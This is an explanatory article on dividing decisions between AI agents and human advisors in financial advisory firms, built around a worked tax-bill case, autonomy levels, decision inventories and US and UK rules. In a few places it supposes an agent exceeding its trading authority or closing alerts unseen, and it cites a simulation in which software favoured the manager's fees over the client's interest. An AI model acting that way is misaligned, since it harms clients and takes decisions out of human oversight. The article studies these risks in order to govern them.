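# Dividing decisions between AI and people in advisory firms

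## What is being divided, and between whom

A financial advisory firm earns fees by telling people what to do with their money and, in many cases, by doing it for them. This involves many decisions, such as how much a client can afford to spend, which holdings to sell, when to send the cash, and how to word the letter that explains it. For most of the industry's history, people made nearly all of these decisions, while software did the calculations and kept the records. Firms now also use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps and can use software tools such as a client database or an order system. A firm that uses them has to settle which decisions the AI may make and carry out, which it may only make recommendations on, and which a named person must make. Law, tax and consulting firms face the same problem, but financial advice is the clearest case because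 its rules treat the firm and the individual advisor separately.

Suppose a retired client of a US firm with 40 advisors needs $180,000 by April to pay a tax bill. Someone has to decide what to sell, and someone has to send the money. This request, the tax-bill case, is routine but involves every party that matters.

### The parties and their decisions

The client owns the money, so every decision about it is initially hers, including whether to follow advice at all. She can hand some of those decisions to the firm. In a discretionary account, the client has authorised the firm to trade without asking each time, while in any other account the firm recommends trades and the client accepts or rejects them. The firm may therefore sell $180,000 of the retired client's bonds without asking her if her account is discretionary, but otherwise it must get her approval first.

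The advisor is the person who advises the client and decides what to recommend. (The US legal term "investment adviser", with an e, usually means the firm.) The firm is the licensed business that gives the advice in its own name. It chooses which clients to take on, which products its advisors may recommend and which software they may use. A supervisor oversees the advisors' work for the firm and often has final authority over particular actions, meaning the right to approve, change or refuse them before they take effect. For example, a firm might require a supervisor's signature on any transfer above $100,000.

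The supplier is the outside company that provides the AI model or the product built on it. It decides how the product works and when to change it, but has no say over any client's money. Anthropic's head of asset and wealth management described a similar division when LPL, a large US brokerage, and Orion, a wealth technology company, adopted the AI developer's plug-ins. He said in InvestmentNews' *LPL, Orion add Anthropic's new AI for advisors* that firms would build their own versions, "controlled by their compliance teams". This is a seller's description, and it omits how much the underlying model's behaviour shapes whatever a firm builds on it.

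Each of these parties holds decision rights, meaning recognised authority to make particular decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) lists contracts, corporate charters, customs and the law as possible sources of such rights. For advice firms, the law settles some of these rights in advance. An AI agent holds no licence and signs no client agreement, so it is not a sixth party and may make only decisions that the firm or one of its people already has the right to make. If nobody at the firm may trade in an account without asking the client, the firm's software may not do so either.

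### Three ways to assign a decision

*AI acts* means the AI makes the decision and carries it out within set limits, and people check afterwards, if at all. For example, after a client meeting, the software files the notes, creates the follow-up tasks and books the next appointment in an open slot. Joe McQuaid, chief operating officer of the wealth management company Concurrent, named meeting follow-ups as one of the best places to start (Greenberg, 2026, *Agentic AI moves advisory firms beyond the chatbot, executives say*).

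*AI advises* means that the AI prepares material or makes a recommendation, and an authorised person decides and may ignore what the AI provided. Gene Farrell, who runs the estate-planning software company Vanilla, gave Greenberg the example of an AI agent that goes through an advisor's clients and flags a rental property that the owner never put into the family trust. The advisor then decides whether to raise it.

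A *reserved decision* is one that only a named person may make, on their own judgment, whatever the AI has prepared. For example, a firm could sensibly reserve the decision whether to tell a newly widowed client to sell the family house.

A person has the final word in both of the last two, but the firm expects different things of that person. Where the AI advises, a member of the trading staff may accept a suggested list of small trades unchanged, and the firm is satisfied with that. Where a decision is reserved, the named advisor has to form her own view, and simply accepting the AI's does not meet that requirement.

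A firm has to set the AI's role separately for each decision, so approving "the AI tool" as a whole leaves those roles undecided. In the tax-bill case, the same agent might look up the balances and calculate the shortfall without asking anyone, propose which holdings to sell, and have no part in deciding whether the client should sell at all or borrow against her portfolio.

### Authority and autonomy

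*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, a preprint on supply chains (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes an AI agent's authority (which decisions it may make) from its autonomy (how independently it carries them out). Sales material tends to treat the two as the same. An agent that compares account records every night unsupervised has a great deal of autonomy but almost no authority, because it can only report mismatches. An agent that a trader starts by hand and watches step by step, but that may choose which batches of shares to sell, has little autonomy but more authority, because its choices affect the client's tax bill.

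The practice of grading automation by level comes from engineering. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own AI agents by risk, traces it to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and each stage could be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. A firm could, for example, fully automate gathering information but leave carrying out the decision entirely to people. They also warned that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. Driving automation was later given its own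 levels, which are now a basis for regulation and industry practice.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. Its five levels differ only in the user's role, while the model, its tools and its surroundings stay the same. The last column below applies each level to the tax-bill case.

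| User's role | How the work runs | Tax-bill case |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The advisor works out the sale and asks the agent for a cash balance |
| Collaborator | User and agent plan and work side by side, and the user can take over | The agent totals the holdings while the advisor picks candidates for sale |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences | The agent drafts the plan and asks whether the client is attached to any holding |
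| Approver | The agent turns to the user only for approval in specified risky situations | The agent places the sale itself unless it exceeds a set amount |
| Observer | The agent runs alone; the user can only monitor | The agent sells and sends the cash; the advisor reads the log |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice. A very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can safely run alone on a simple, well-bounded task. Trumpler and colleagues offer some support from a simulated supply chain. Autonomy was only weakly linked to costs, and more of it helped the companies furthest from the customer but hurt those closest. Simulated stock orders differ greatly from financial advice, but the result counts against the assumption that a better model should automatically get more autonomy.

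A firm that has set an agent's level of autonomy still has to decide what the agent is allowed to do. An agent at the "observer" level, for example, might be allowed only to correct postcodes, which is less alarming than the label sounds.

### Formal and real authority

A firm can state in writing that the advisor decides, even if the AI's recommendation determines the outcome in nearly every case. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over the board, but top executives may dominate it in practice. Those executives, in turn, often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

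Their model has a superior and a subordinate choosing among projects that look alike until someone investigates. The superior learns enough to judge them with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can raise the odds by spending more effort. An informed superior picks the project she likes best. An uninformed one accepts what the subordinate proposes, because choosing blind could turn out worse. Her expected payoff when she holds formal authority is

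*u* = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is her profit from her own favourite project, *α* is the fraction of that profit she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort. The middle term is the one that matters here. With probability (1 − *E*)*e* the subordinate's judgment settles the matter, although the superior signs.

In an invented example, an advisor looks properly into one case in five, so *E* is 0.2, and an AI agent has a recommendation ready 95% of the time. The advisor's own judgment then settles 20% of cases and the agent's settles 76%. In the remaining 4%, the advisor hasn't looked properly into the case and the agent has no recommendation, so no action is taken. The advisor has approved every action that went ahead, and the firm's records will show a human decision each time.

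An advisor need not be lazy to accept recommendations unread. As long as they are usually worth something to her (*α* above zero), accepting them is sensible when she has not had time to investigate. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority downwards, and two of them will be familiar in any advice firm: overload, when a superior has too many matters under her, and urgency, when a decision cannot wait for a thorough look, as with an April tax deadline.

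The model is about people, and only part of it carries over to software. Its subordinate may prefer a different project from his superior because he cares about perks and his career. An AI agent can diverge without such motives, for example if somebody set it to minimise this year's tax when the client cares more about a steady income. The paper's main argument for giving formal authority away is that a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to go and find things out. This argument carries over less easily, because software has no initiative to encourage in that sense. A firm that lets an AI act therefore needs some other justification, such as speed or cost.

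*From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) describes a model in which a firm may hold back from delegating to an AI that outperforms its staff, because delegating would weaken the staff's incentive to develop judgment. Espinal Maya's review of 120 papers on AI and workplace design found only 14 with direct evidence on who holds decision authority, so most of what can be said on the subject is theoretical.

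### Software that chose investments before language models

Advice firms let software make investment decisions well before chatbots arrived. Robo-advisors asked a customer to fill in a questionnaire, put her money into a ready-made portfolio and adjusted it afterwards. Roberts (2026), in *Should you trust AI to manage your money?*, dates the excitement about them to 2016, though the first such services are several years older. Large firms soon built their own versions. A product manager at the brokerage Robinhood told Roberts that the earlier tools simply slotted customers into one of 20 or so baskets of exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares). The manager was promoting a successor, but the description explains why firms could let the software act, in the sense defined above. People had chosen the baskets and written the sorting rules beforehand, and there were few enough possible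 outcomes for someone to inspect them all.

With language models, nobody can check all the answers in advance, because nobody can list every situation a customer might be in. The same manager says that Robinhood's newer service, Strategies, which has 250,000 customers and is guided by human advisors, can allow for a customer whose wealth is mostly stock options or who plans to buy a home.

### Agents in advice firms in 2026

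The most quoted example is BNY, a New York bank whose Pershing division serves advisory firms and which uses what it calls digital employees. According to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), a digital employee can be a bundle of agents that runs autonomously or semi-autonomously and has its own login and email address. The count varies by date. InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) reported 134 in February, alongside about 48,100 human staff. PYMNTS's *BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026) reported roughly 140 in April, and The Daily Upside's *Agentic AI Arrives in Advisor Offices* reports that a Pershing executive claimed 160 at a conference that spring. All of these numbers come from the company, and no outsider appears to have checked them.

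The bank's digital employees handle administrative and operational tasks under human managers, and none of this work is advice to clients. The head of payment operations, who oversees nine of them along with thousands of people, described their work as "very specific repetitive tasks" in NASCUS's *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (2026). In the same piece, the bank's finance chief said that its falling headcount had little to do with AI yet. The agents' badge numbers help the bank keep track of them but don't give them any decision rights.

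Suppliers have meanwhile begun selling agents directly to advisors. In June, Salesforce, whose software many firms use for client records, launched Agentic Advisor and promised that it would automate the full advisor workflow (Almazora, 2026, *Salesforce launches Agentic Advisor as AI notetakers threaten CRM dominance*). In September, Vanilla, SS&C and FinTurk released agent features for spotting planning gaps and monitoring accounts (Almazora, 2026, *Wealthtech vendors embed AI agents deeper into advisor workflows*). On 14 September, Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Advisors, which helps to prepare meetings, review portfolios and handle follow-up work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets financial advisers with new Claude tool*. Charles Schwab, which holds client assets for independent advisory firms, has since announced that they can access the product through its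 platform (*Schwab Advisor Services Expands AI Inside Schwab Advisor Center*). Schwab says it serves more than 17,000 firms that could use the product, but the announcement gives no figure for how many do.

Surveys show that AI use is widespread among advisors, though mostly for lighter work. In a May 2026 poll of 201 US advisors by Morning Consult and the brokerage Edward Jones, which Greenberg cites, 82% used AI in their practice. Figures in The Daily Upside suggest that 58% of advisors use it to summarise information and 42% use it in investment research. Neither source measures how many firms let an AI carry out a decision.

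Few should be doing so where clients are concerned, by the suppliers' own account. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Targets Financial Advisors With New Claude Tool* reports that, according to Anthropic, the product asks for explicit permission before any action and gives no direct investment advice. In the terms used above, the AI advises and the advisor decides. If the product works as described, the permission step ensures that the advisor has formal authority, but her real authority depends on whether she looks into the case before approving the action, which the supplier can't control.

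## Listing the decisions in an advice process

A firm that wants to divide decisions between AI and people first needs a list of those decisions, and the names of its services are too broad for this. For example, CFP Board's *The 7 Step Financial Planning Process* (2018), which explains the standards for certified planners in the US, divides "financial planning" into seven steps. A planner must complete the first five, and is also responsible for the last two, implementing the recommendations and monitoring them, unless the client agreement excludes those steps.

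Seven steps are still too few, because a single step can include several decisions. Developing a recommendation, for example, involves choosing which accounts to look at, which options to compare and which option to recommend. A firm might let software choose the accounts but want an experienced advisor to choose the recommendation, and it can't specify that if the list treats both decisions as one step.

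### What counts as a decision

In *The Decision Inventory*, Proctor warns against listing tasks as if they were decisions. "Review the application" is a task, while "decide whether the application may proceed without further checks" is a decision. "Prepare the client's file" leaves unclear what could go differently, so a better entry is "decide whether the file is recent enough to rely on". Proctor, a consultant who sells this kind of analysis, says that most critical processes contain between eight and twenty decisions once the tasks are removed. He gives no data for that range, but it is a handy check, because a list of three probably covers whole stages of work and a list of ninety probably includes steps too small to count as decisions.

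The firm then needs to know five things about each decision: what starts it, what information it uses, who acts on the result, what happens to the client if it is wrong, and whether the firm can undo it. The trigger matters because an agent may begin work when a date arrives or the data changes, without anyone asking. Some of the information may exist only in an advisor's memory. Knowing who acts on the result shows the firm whether a person will see it before anything happens. Proctor would add the current owner and the limits of that person's authority. Frameworks for assigning decisions, such as the one from the research centre MIT CISR, which sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk, are useful only once the firm has this list.

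These facts also help a firm decide when to stop splitting a decision into parts. Two parts need separate rows if these facts differ between them and the firm might assign them to different people or systems.

### The tax-bill case in ten decisions

Some invented details make the tax-bill case more concrete. The client has a taxable investment account and an individual retirement account (IRA), whose withdrawals count as taxable income. The two accounts together hold $1.2 million, with a target of 40% in bonds. She also has savings at a bank unconnected to the firm.

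| Decision | What starts it | Information it uses | Who acts on the result | If it is wrong | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are the records current? | The client's request | Last review, meeting notes, account data | Whoever works out her need | Every later decision rests on old facts | Yes, until someone acts on them |
| 2. What does she need, and by when? | The request | Tax bill, other spending, payment date | Whoever looks for the money | She gets too little, or gets it late | Yes, until the deadline is near |
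| 3. Which accounts should the search cover? | The search for cash, or a setting from months earlier | Account list, data links, tax treatment | Whoever builds the options | She pays tax that another account would have spared her | Yes, if someone notices the gap |
| 4. Which options reach the advisor, and in what order? | A set of possible options | Costs, taxes, risks, the firm's product menu | The advisor | Nobody considers a better option | Yes, if someone looks beyond the list |
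| 5. Which option should the firm recommend? | The shortlist | The shortlist and her circumstances | Whoever checks the recommendation | She sells or borrows on poor advice | Yes, until the orders go out |
| 6. Is it in her best interest? | A proposed recommendation | Her whole situation, costs, alternatives | The advisor, who proceeds or starts again | The firm harms her and fails in its duty | Yes, until the orders go out |
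| 7. What should the firm tell her? | A recommendation that has passed | Reasons, costs, risks, alternatives | The client | She agrees to something she misunderstands | Partly, if the correction arrives in time |
| 8. Does she consent? | The firm's explanation | What she has heard, and her own wishes | Whoever releases the orders | The firm trades against her wishes | She can withdraw consent until the trades go through |
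| 9. Should the sale orders and the cash transfer go out? | Her consent | Orders, bank details, record of consent | Broker and bank | The wrong holdings go, or the cash reaches a stranger | The sale at a cost, the transfer often not |
| 10. Which later alerts should someone see, and which should close? | A change in the accounts or a missed payment | Targets, thresholds, payment status | Whoever receives the alert, if anyone does | A problem grows unseen | Depends on when someone finds it |

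The client makes decision 8. If her account is discretionary, the row becomes a check that the sale falls within what she authorised. Decision 9 should be split into two rows in any firm where one person releases trades and another releases cash, since buying the bonds back is much easier than recovering money from the wrong bank account.

Mistakes in the first two decisions spread to all the others. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates most of this business, set out their view of a firm's duty of care in the *Staff Bulletin*, which has no legal force of its own. They say firms and advisors need a reasonable basis to believe that their advice doesn't rest on materially inaccurate, incomplete or outdated information about the client. AI already helps to record that information. Morgan Stanley's Debrief turns a client meeting into notes, action items, an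 editable follow-up email and an entry in the client database, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026). If the notes leave out a client's remark that she has promised her daughter $60,000 in May, her record will be wrong despite its recent date.

Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, simulated omissions of this kind. They wrote four client mandates, including one for a retiree drawing on her savings, and had software choose among combinations of portfolio and service in eight situations. When they left the client's liabilities out of the instructions, two of the choices broke her liquidity requirements, although the software had correctly optimised for the instructions it was given. The researchers invented the clients' preferences and the growth returns, so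 the result doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Even so, checking the calculations behind a recommendation won't reveal a debt that nobody entered.

Choosing an option and judging whether it is in the client's best interest are separate decisions, because one option will always rank first, even if none is suitable. The SEC staff point out that the "most appropriate" option on a firm's limited menu may still not be in a client's best interest, in which case the firm shouldn't recommend anything on that menu. Similarly, an agent asked for the best bonds to sell will name some, even if the client would do better to use her savings.

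### Choices that look like preparation

Firms tend to overlook three of the ten decisions: which accounts to search, which options to show and which alerts to close. All three look like groundwork for somebody else's decision. Tsipursky (2026), in *Wealth Managers Need AI Decision Boundary Before Agents Expand*, takes roughly this view, placing information gathering and scenario comparison in a "preparation zone" whose output is useful but "not yet a decision". That is reasonable if the advisor can still see everything the AI saw, as when a summary is attached to the original documents. But if the AI filters the options, she can't weigh the ones it removed. Tsipursky also warns that when an agent links several steps, a small early error can look authoritative by the end.

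The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a broader view in draft guidance from 2026. Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that the draft treats any conclusion reached after analysis as a decision if it may influence what someone does. Taken literally, this would put nearly every search result on a firm's list. A narrower, more practical test for an advice firm is whether the step removes or rearranges something that the next person would otherwise have seen.

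The EU's highest court considered a similar question about credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A credit agency produced the score, and a lender granted or refused the loan. The court declined to treat the scoring as only a preparatory act, because a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, according to the commentary *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges took this heavy reliance from the German court's description of the facts. The case is about data protection, not investment advice, but the reasoning also applies to a shortlist, which determines more of the outcome the more closely advisors follow it.

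**Which accounts to search.** Whoever connected the agent to the firm's data may have decided this months before the client called. Suppose the link to her taxable account has failed, so the agent finds only the IRA. If she pays 24% tax on withdrawals, she must withdraw about $237,000 to get $180,000 after about $57,000 in tax. She would owe almost no tax if she instead sold bonds in the taxable account that are worth about what she paid for them. An advisor who knows the client would probably notice the missing account. But the advisor may not know about the client's savings at the outside bank, and if no system records them, nothing on the advisor's screen will prompt her to ask.

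**Which options to show, and in what order.** Suppose the software finds eight ways to raise the money and shows the advisor three. If the shortlist omits the best option in one case in ten, she will miss it in those cases however carefully she studies the three she sees. Studying the options gives her real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, only over those on the shortlist.

The order of the list can also affect the model, and then the advisor. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) reports that reversing the order in which a language model receives the same items can substantially change how it ranks them. Long lists seem to make this worse. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose options nearer the front as the number of options grew, even though the right answers were spread evenly, and this persisted when the researchers reversed the numbering.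 Those tests used general questions and medical records, among other material, so they don't measure the effect in advice firms. In finance, *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) cites earlier work in which the order of two investments influenced which one a model preferred. The size of the effect varied with the model's size and its instructions.

An agent that receives the firm's 300 funds in alphabetical order may therefore favour those near the start of the alphabet. Giving it fewer funds might help, but then somebody has to decide which ones to leave out. The first of these studies proposes having the model choose repeatedly from smaller sets, which reduces the bias but does not determine what goes into the sets.

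People may be even more sensitive to order than AI agents are. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports an experiment with randomly ordered items in which humans showed the stronger position bias. Whatever the software lists first therefore has an advantage that has little to do with its merits. This advantage is separate from any general tendency of reviewers to rely on AI material.

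If the model makes up the options rather than choosing from a menu, the firm has even less to inspect. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) calls such models "emergent choice architects" because they produce a short list of brands that no manager has explicitly selected. Under the SEC staff's approach, by contrast, a firm should start with a broad range of investments that generally fit the client, then narrow it for reasons specific to her, such as excluding hard-to-sell investments if she needs ready cash. Comparing different share classes of a single fund would not normally be enough. The comparison should also happen before anyone chooses, so the firm should not ask an agent to fill in the alternatives afterwards.

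Firms have misjudged this step in UK recruitment. The ICO's *How are employers automating their recruitment processes?* found that some employers may wrongly class their tools as decision support when the tools could be making decisions. Blake Morgan's *When the computer says no* reports that human involvement was minimal, particularly in shortlisting. If software turns applicants away at that stage, the manager who interviews the others has no say in those rejections, however careful the interviews are.

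**Which alerts to close.** After the sale, the client's portfolio is worth $1.02 million. If the whole $180,000 came from bonds, their share of the portfolio has fallen from 40% to about 29%. Software that watches for differences of more than five percentage points would raise an alert, which an agent could then close because a known withdrawal explains the change. The explanation is correct, but nobody has asked whether a retired client should now have about 70% of her money in other, probably riskier, investments. An unnecessary alert wastes a few minutes and is easy to notice, but a wrongly closed one is found only if somebody looks through the closed alerts.

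Proctor describes the same problem among medical device makers. Whether a complaint is serious enough to report to regulators is an important decision, yet in his experience whoever is sorting complaints that day often shapes it without having been given the authority to do so.

### Ways to build the list

Asking advisors how they work is quick and brings out reasons that no system records. But experts tend to leave out much of what they do when they describe it. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) tested this with three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure to open a patient's airway. They left out an average of 73% of the decision steps. Structured prompting in a later interview raised the share of all steps they described from 44% to 66%, so about a third were still missing. The sample was tiny and the profession very different, but experienced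 advisors may be no better at noticing their own choices.

The list also depends on what the interviewer is looking for. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) drew on an interview and industry reports to find tasks for testing AI agents. The tasks included client summaries, compliance checks and scheduling, but discretionary investment judgments were left for later work so that results could be scored objectively. That makes sense for a benchmark, but a firm that listed its decisions this way would leave out the most important ones. The workshops in FICO's *Unlocking Decision Automation with a 5 Stage Workshop Approach* identify each point where a process will need an automated decision, so they could also miss decisions that nobody plans to automate.

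A firm can start its list from its process documents. Wealth Solutions Report's *The AI Agent Is Only as Smart as Your Workflow* recommends diagrams in a standard notation that show decision points, responsible people, deadlines and exceptions. But these documents describe the intended process, which may differ from how people work. A single box labelled "prepare options" can also include both decisions 3 and 4.

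System logs show what happened and when, including things that people have forgotten. They contain little about phone calls or why an advisor changed her mind. They may also omit options that the program never displayed on her screen. Someone has to read the program's rules and settings to find those, and InRule's *Decision Inventory* lists software code among the places to look.

Proctor prefers to follow a sample of real cases from beginning to end. Wherever a case could have gone differently, the firm asks who chose, on what basis, with what information and under what authority. He expects this to take weeks. It is probably the best way to find decisions that people make without noticing, although he offers no data comparing it with the alternatives. But a random sample of 20 cases has about a two-in-three chance of missing a decision that comes up in 2% of cases. An alert that software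 closed may also never have become a case, so the sample should include some closed alerts and some clients for whom the firm did nothing.

A firm with 40 advisors could draft the list of decisions from its documents, correct it in interviews, and then trace perhaps 20 recent requests for cash while checking the logs and software settings.

### Two common errors

The first mistake is to list tools instead of decisions. FINRA's *Types of AI Agents*, from the body that oversees US brokerages, sorts agents into types such as conversational, process automation and trade execution agents. This works well for its purpose of establishing common terminology, but it would fail as a basis for dividing decisions, because a single trade execution agent, as FINRA describes it, may analyse the market, form a strategy and carry out the trades. One decision can also depend on several tools. The order of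 the client's options may come from a data feed, a planning program and a language model together, and a firm that reviews each tool separately may never review the order.

The other error is to let whoever configures the software set the boundary. Matthew Arthurs writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *What Decision Rights Should AI Have?* that most insurers never explicitly decide which decisions the model makes, so the person setting up the rules that day decides. This is one columnist's opinion, without survey figures, but the same thing could easily happen in the tax-bill case, where a technician who enters "3" as the maximum number of options has made part of decision 4. The ICO's draft guidance, as Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* explains, leaves out systems that only apply rules a human has already set, which implies that whoever wrote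 the rules made the real choice.

Such settings can cost clients money. In the simulation by Kurz and colleagues, a weight determined how much the wealth manager's interests counted relative to the client's. With their chosen weights, the software picked a higher service tier than was best for the client in six of the eight situations. This cost the client between €1,178 and €2,264 and gained the manager between €3,062 and €10,381. The researchers disclosed their weights, but in a firm the equivalent might be a supplier's default value that no advisor has ever seen.

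The firm can find these choices by going through the software's settings and matching each one to a row in the list. If a setting changes what an advisor or client sees and matches no row, the list is missing a decision.

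## What law and regulators settle in advance

Law and regulators dictate how a firm must assign some of the decisions on its list. The law does not always require a human to sign off on AI advice, although people in the industry often say it does. That mistake comes from confusing three kinds of rule.

A *responsibility rule* determines who is responsible for a decision, whoever or whatever makes it. If the firm in the tax-bill case recommends selling the wrong bonds, it has failed its duty to the client whether an advisor or a program picked them. Similarly, licensing rules ensure that a business under the regulator's authority is responsible for the advice. A *participation rule* requires a person to do something, such as approve an order or read a text before the client sees it. A *consent rule* requires the client's agreement.

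A responsibility rule allows a firm to let the AI act, though mistakes may have serious consequences for the firm. A participation rule removes that option for the step it covers. Under a consent rule, the client or someone she has authorised must give approval, so a firm can't comply by adding another internal reviewer.

### Advice without a human

A US registration rule is probably the best evidence against the general claim that the law requires a person to approve each piece of advice. Small investment advisers normally register with a state, but an exemption lets them register with the SEC if they advise all their clients exclusively through an interactive website. Under the SEC's 2024 amendments, software has to generate that advice from the information each client enters, so a firm whose staff worked out the recommendations themselves would not qualify. The SEC is unlikely to have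 written this rule if it thought the law required a person's approval each time.

SEC staff guidance from 2017 takes the same approach to robo-advisers, which owe clients the same fiduciary duty as any other investment adviser. The staff concentrated on whether the questionnaire collects enough information, whether clients understand the service and whether the firm tests its algorithm. In 2018 the SEC fined the robo-adviser Wealthfront $250,000 for falsely telling clients that it monitored their accounts for wash sales, which are repurchases that cancel the tax benefit of selling at a loss. The SEC did not object to the absence of a human approver.

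One US regulator, the Massachusetts Securities Division, said in a 2016 policy statement that fully automated advisers, as then structured, might be inherently unable to meet a fiduciary's obligations. By this argument, if proper advice depends on things that only a person would find out, a rule about who is responsible for advice also requires a person to take part in giving it. The argument has some force in the tax-bill case, where a questionnaire with no box for promised gifts would miss the $60,000 for the client's daughter. But the statement is one state's policy on the questionnaires of ten years ago, and the SEC did not follow it.

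The precedent has limits, though, because those robo-advisers mostly chose among ready-made portfolios. Regulators allowed this, but they may still not accept a language model composing a new recommendation for each client. Hong Kong's regulator treats the two differently.

### United States: best interest

A US firm's duty to its clients depends on how it is registered. An investment adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The SEC's 2019 interpretation divides that duty into care and loyalty. Care means giving advice in the client's best interest after a reasonable inquiry into her finances and goals, seeking best execution of her trades where the firm chooses the broker, and monitoring her situation throughout the relationship. Loyalty means not putting the firm's interests ahead of hers.

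Regulation Best Interest, in force since 2020, applies when a brokerage recommends a trade or an investment strategy to a retail customer. The brokerage must have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest, and it must weigh reasonably available alternatives. The regulation creates no continuing duty to monitor the account unless the brokerage has agreed to do so. Many firms are registered as both brokerages and investment advisers, so a firm first needs to establish which side of the business an AI agent is used in.

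Both duties assign responsibility without specifying who or what must produce the recommendation. The SEC proposed a rule in 2023 on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive technology, but withdrew it in June 2025.

Regulation Best Interest binds both the brokerage and the individual who makes a recommendation, and that individual needs a reasonable basis for believing the recommendation is in the client's best interest. An advisor who forwards an AI's proposal without reading it would struggle to name one. A firm may therefore let software recommend in its own name, with no advisor involved, or have an advisor recommend, but it can't safely present a recommendation as the advisor's when she has formed no view of it. Decision 6 in the tax-bill case is whether the option is in the client's best interest. For that decision, "AI advises" comes very close to a reserved decision whenever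 an advisor's name is on the advice.

### United States: the client's authority

The strictest US limits on an AI agent come from consent rules. In a non-discretionary account, every trade needs the client's consent, even when there is a good reason to make it.

For brokerages, FINRA Rule 3260 requires two steps before anyone uses discretion in a customer's account: the customer must authorise a stated individual or individuals in writing, and the firm must accept the account in writing. A narrow exception covers price and timing. If the retired client says "sell 100 of these bonds today", the broker may choose the moment, normally until the end of that business day. If she says "raise $180,000", somebody still has to choose which bonds to sell, and the exception doesn't cover that choice. An AI agent with permission to "optimise execution" could easily exceed the exception, for example by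 replacing a bond that is hard to sell with a similar one.

A client can't meet the "stated individual" requirement by authorising software, so an AI agent that picks investments in a discretionary brokerage account has to work under the authority of a named person. The rule predates such agents, and its wording doesn't settle how much of the choice that person may leave to an agent. The rule also requires the firm, or a person it has designated, to approve each discretionary order promptly in writing. This is the closest US securities rules come to the human sign-off described in the popular claim. But it covers only discretionary orders at brokerages, and "promptly" allows approval after the order has gone to market.

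Federal law has no equally detailed rule for investment advisers. Their authority comes from the client agreement, and trading beyond it breaches the fiduciary duty. State regulators' model rule lets an adviser start trading on a client's spoken authority but requires written authority within ten business days of the first such trade.

Even when a client has given an investment adviser full discretion over trades, the Advisers Act requires the adviser to give her written disclosure and get her consent before it completes a purchase of her bonds for its own account. Discretion over trades also doesn't let the firm send her money to somebody else, so it needs separate authority to pay the tax office from her account. A firm with the power to withdraw client money must usually follow extra safeguards under the SEC's custody rule. An agent with all of the trading desk's permissions should therefore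 be unable to make the tax payment.

None of these rules requires a person at the firm to receive the client's consent, so she can give it by clicking a button. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid solely because an "electronic agent" took part in forming it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it is meant to bind. A client might one day have her own AI agent approve the sale, and the firm's problem would then be finding out whether she had authorized the agent to do so.

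### United Kingdom: outcomes first

British regulation rests more openly on responsibility. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK firms treat their customers, says in its statement of approach that it does not plan extra regulations for AI and will rely on existing frameworks. The main one for retail clients is the Consumer Duty, which has applied since 2023 and requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* summarises the duty: firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, tell customers what they need to know and help them work towards their financial goals. Each of these obligations concerns what happens to the customer, and a firm can meet or breach them with or without a person in the process.

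Fully automated advice was on the UK market before language models. When the FCA reviewed automated investment services in 2018, its sample included three firms that gave advice only through automated channels. The FCA criticised weaknesses in how firms assessed suitability and disclosed their costs, but did not suggest that a person had to approve each recommendation.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, industry contacts and testing programmes. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), it contains 20 short case studies and covers both tools that support staff decisions and tools that act alone. A firm therefore can't exclude a system by calling it decision support. The FCA paper creates no new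 requirements, however, and leaves each firm to judge what is proportionate.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer lists clearly defined human oversight and escalation triggers among the features that the FCA found in firms using AI responsibly. But *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), from the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports a warning that adding human review does not automatically reduce risk. Manual checks can become box-ticking, and firms can feel safe relying on them while faults in the model or its governance remain. Mondaq (2026) adds that if a firm depends on people stepping in to prevent bad results, it should consider changing the model or how it uses the model. A UK firm therefore does not show that it meets the Consumer Duty just by routing every recommendation past an advisor, and if she spends her day correcting the same error, the firm has reason to fix the system.

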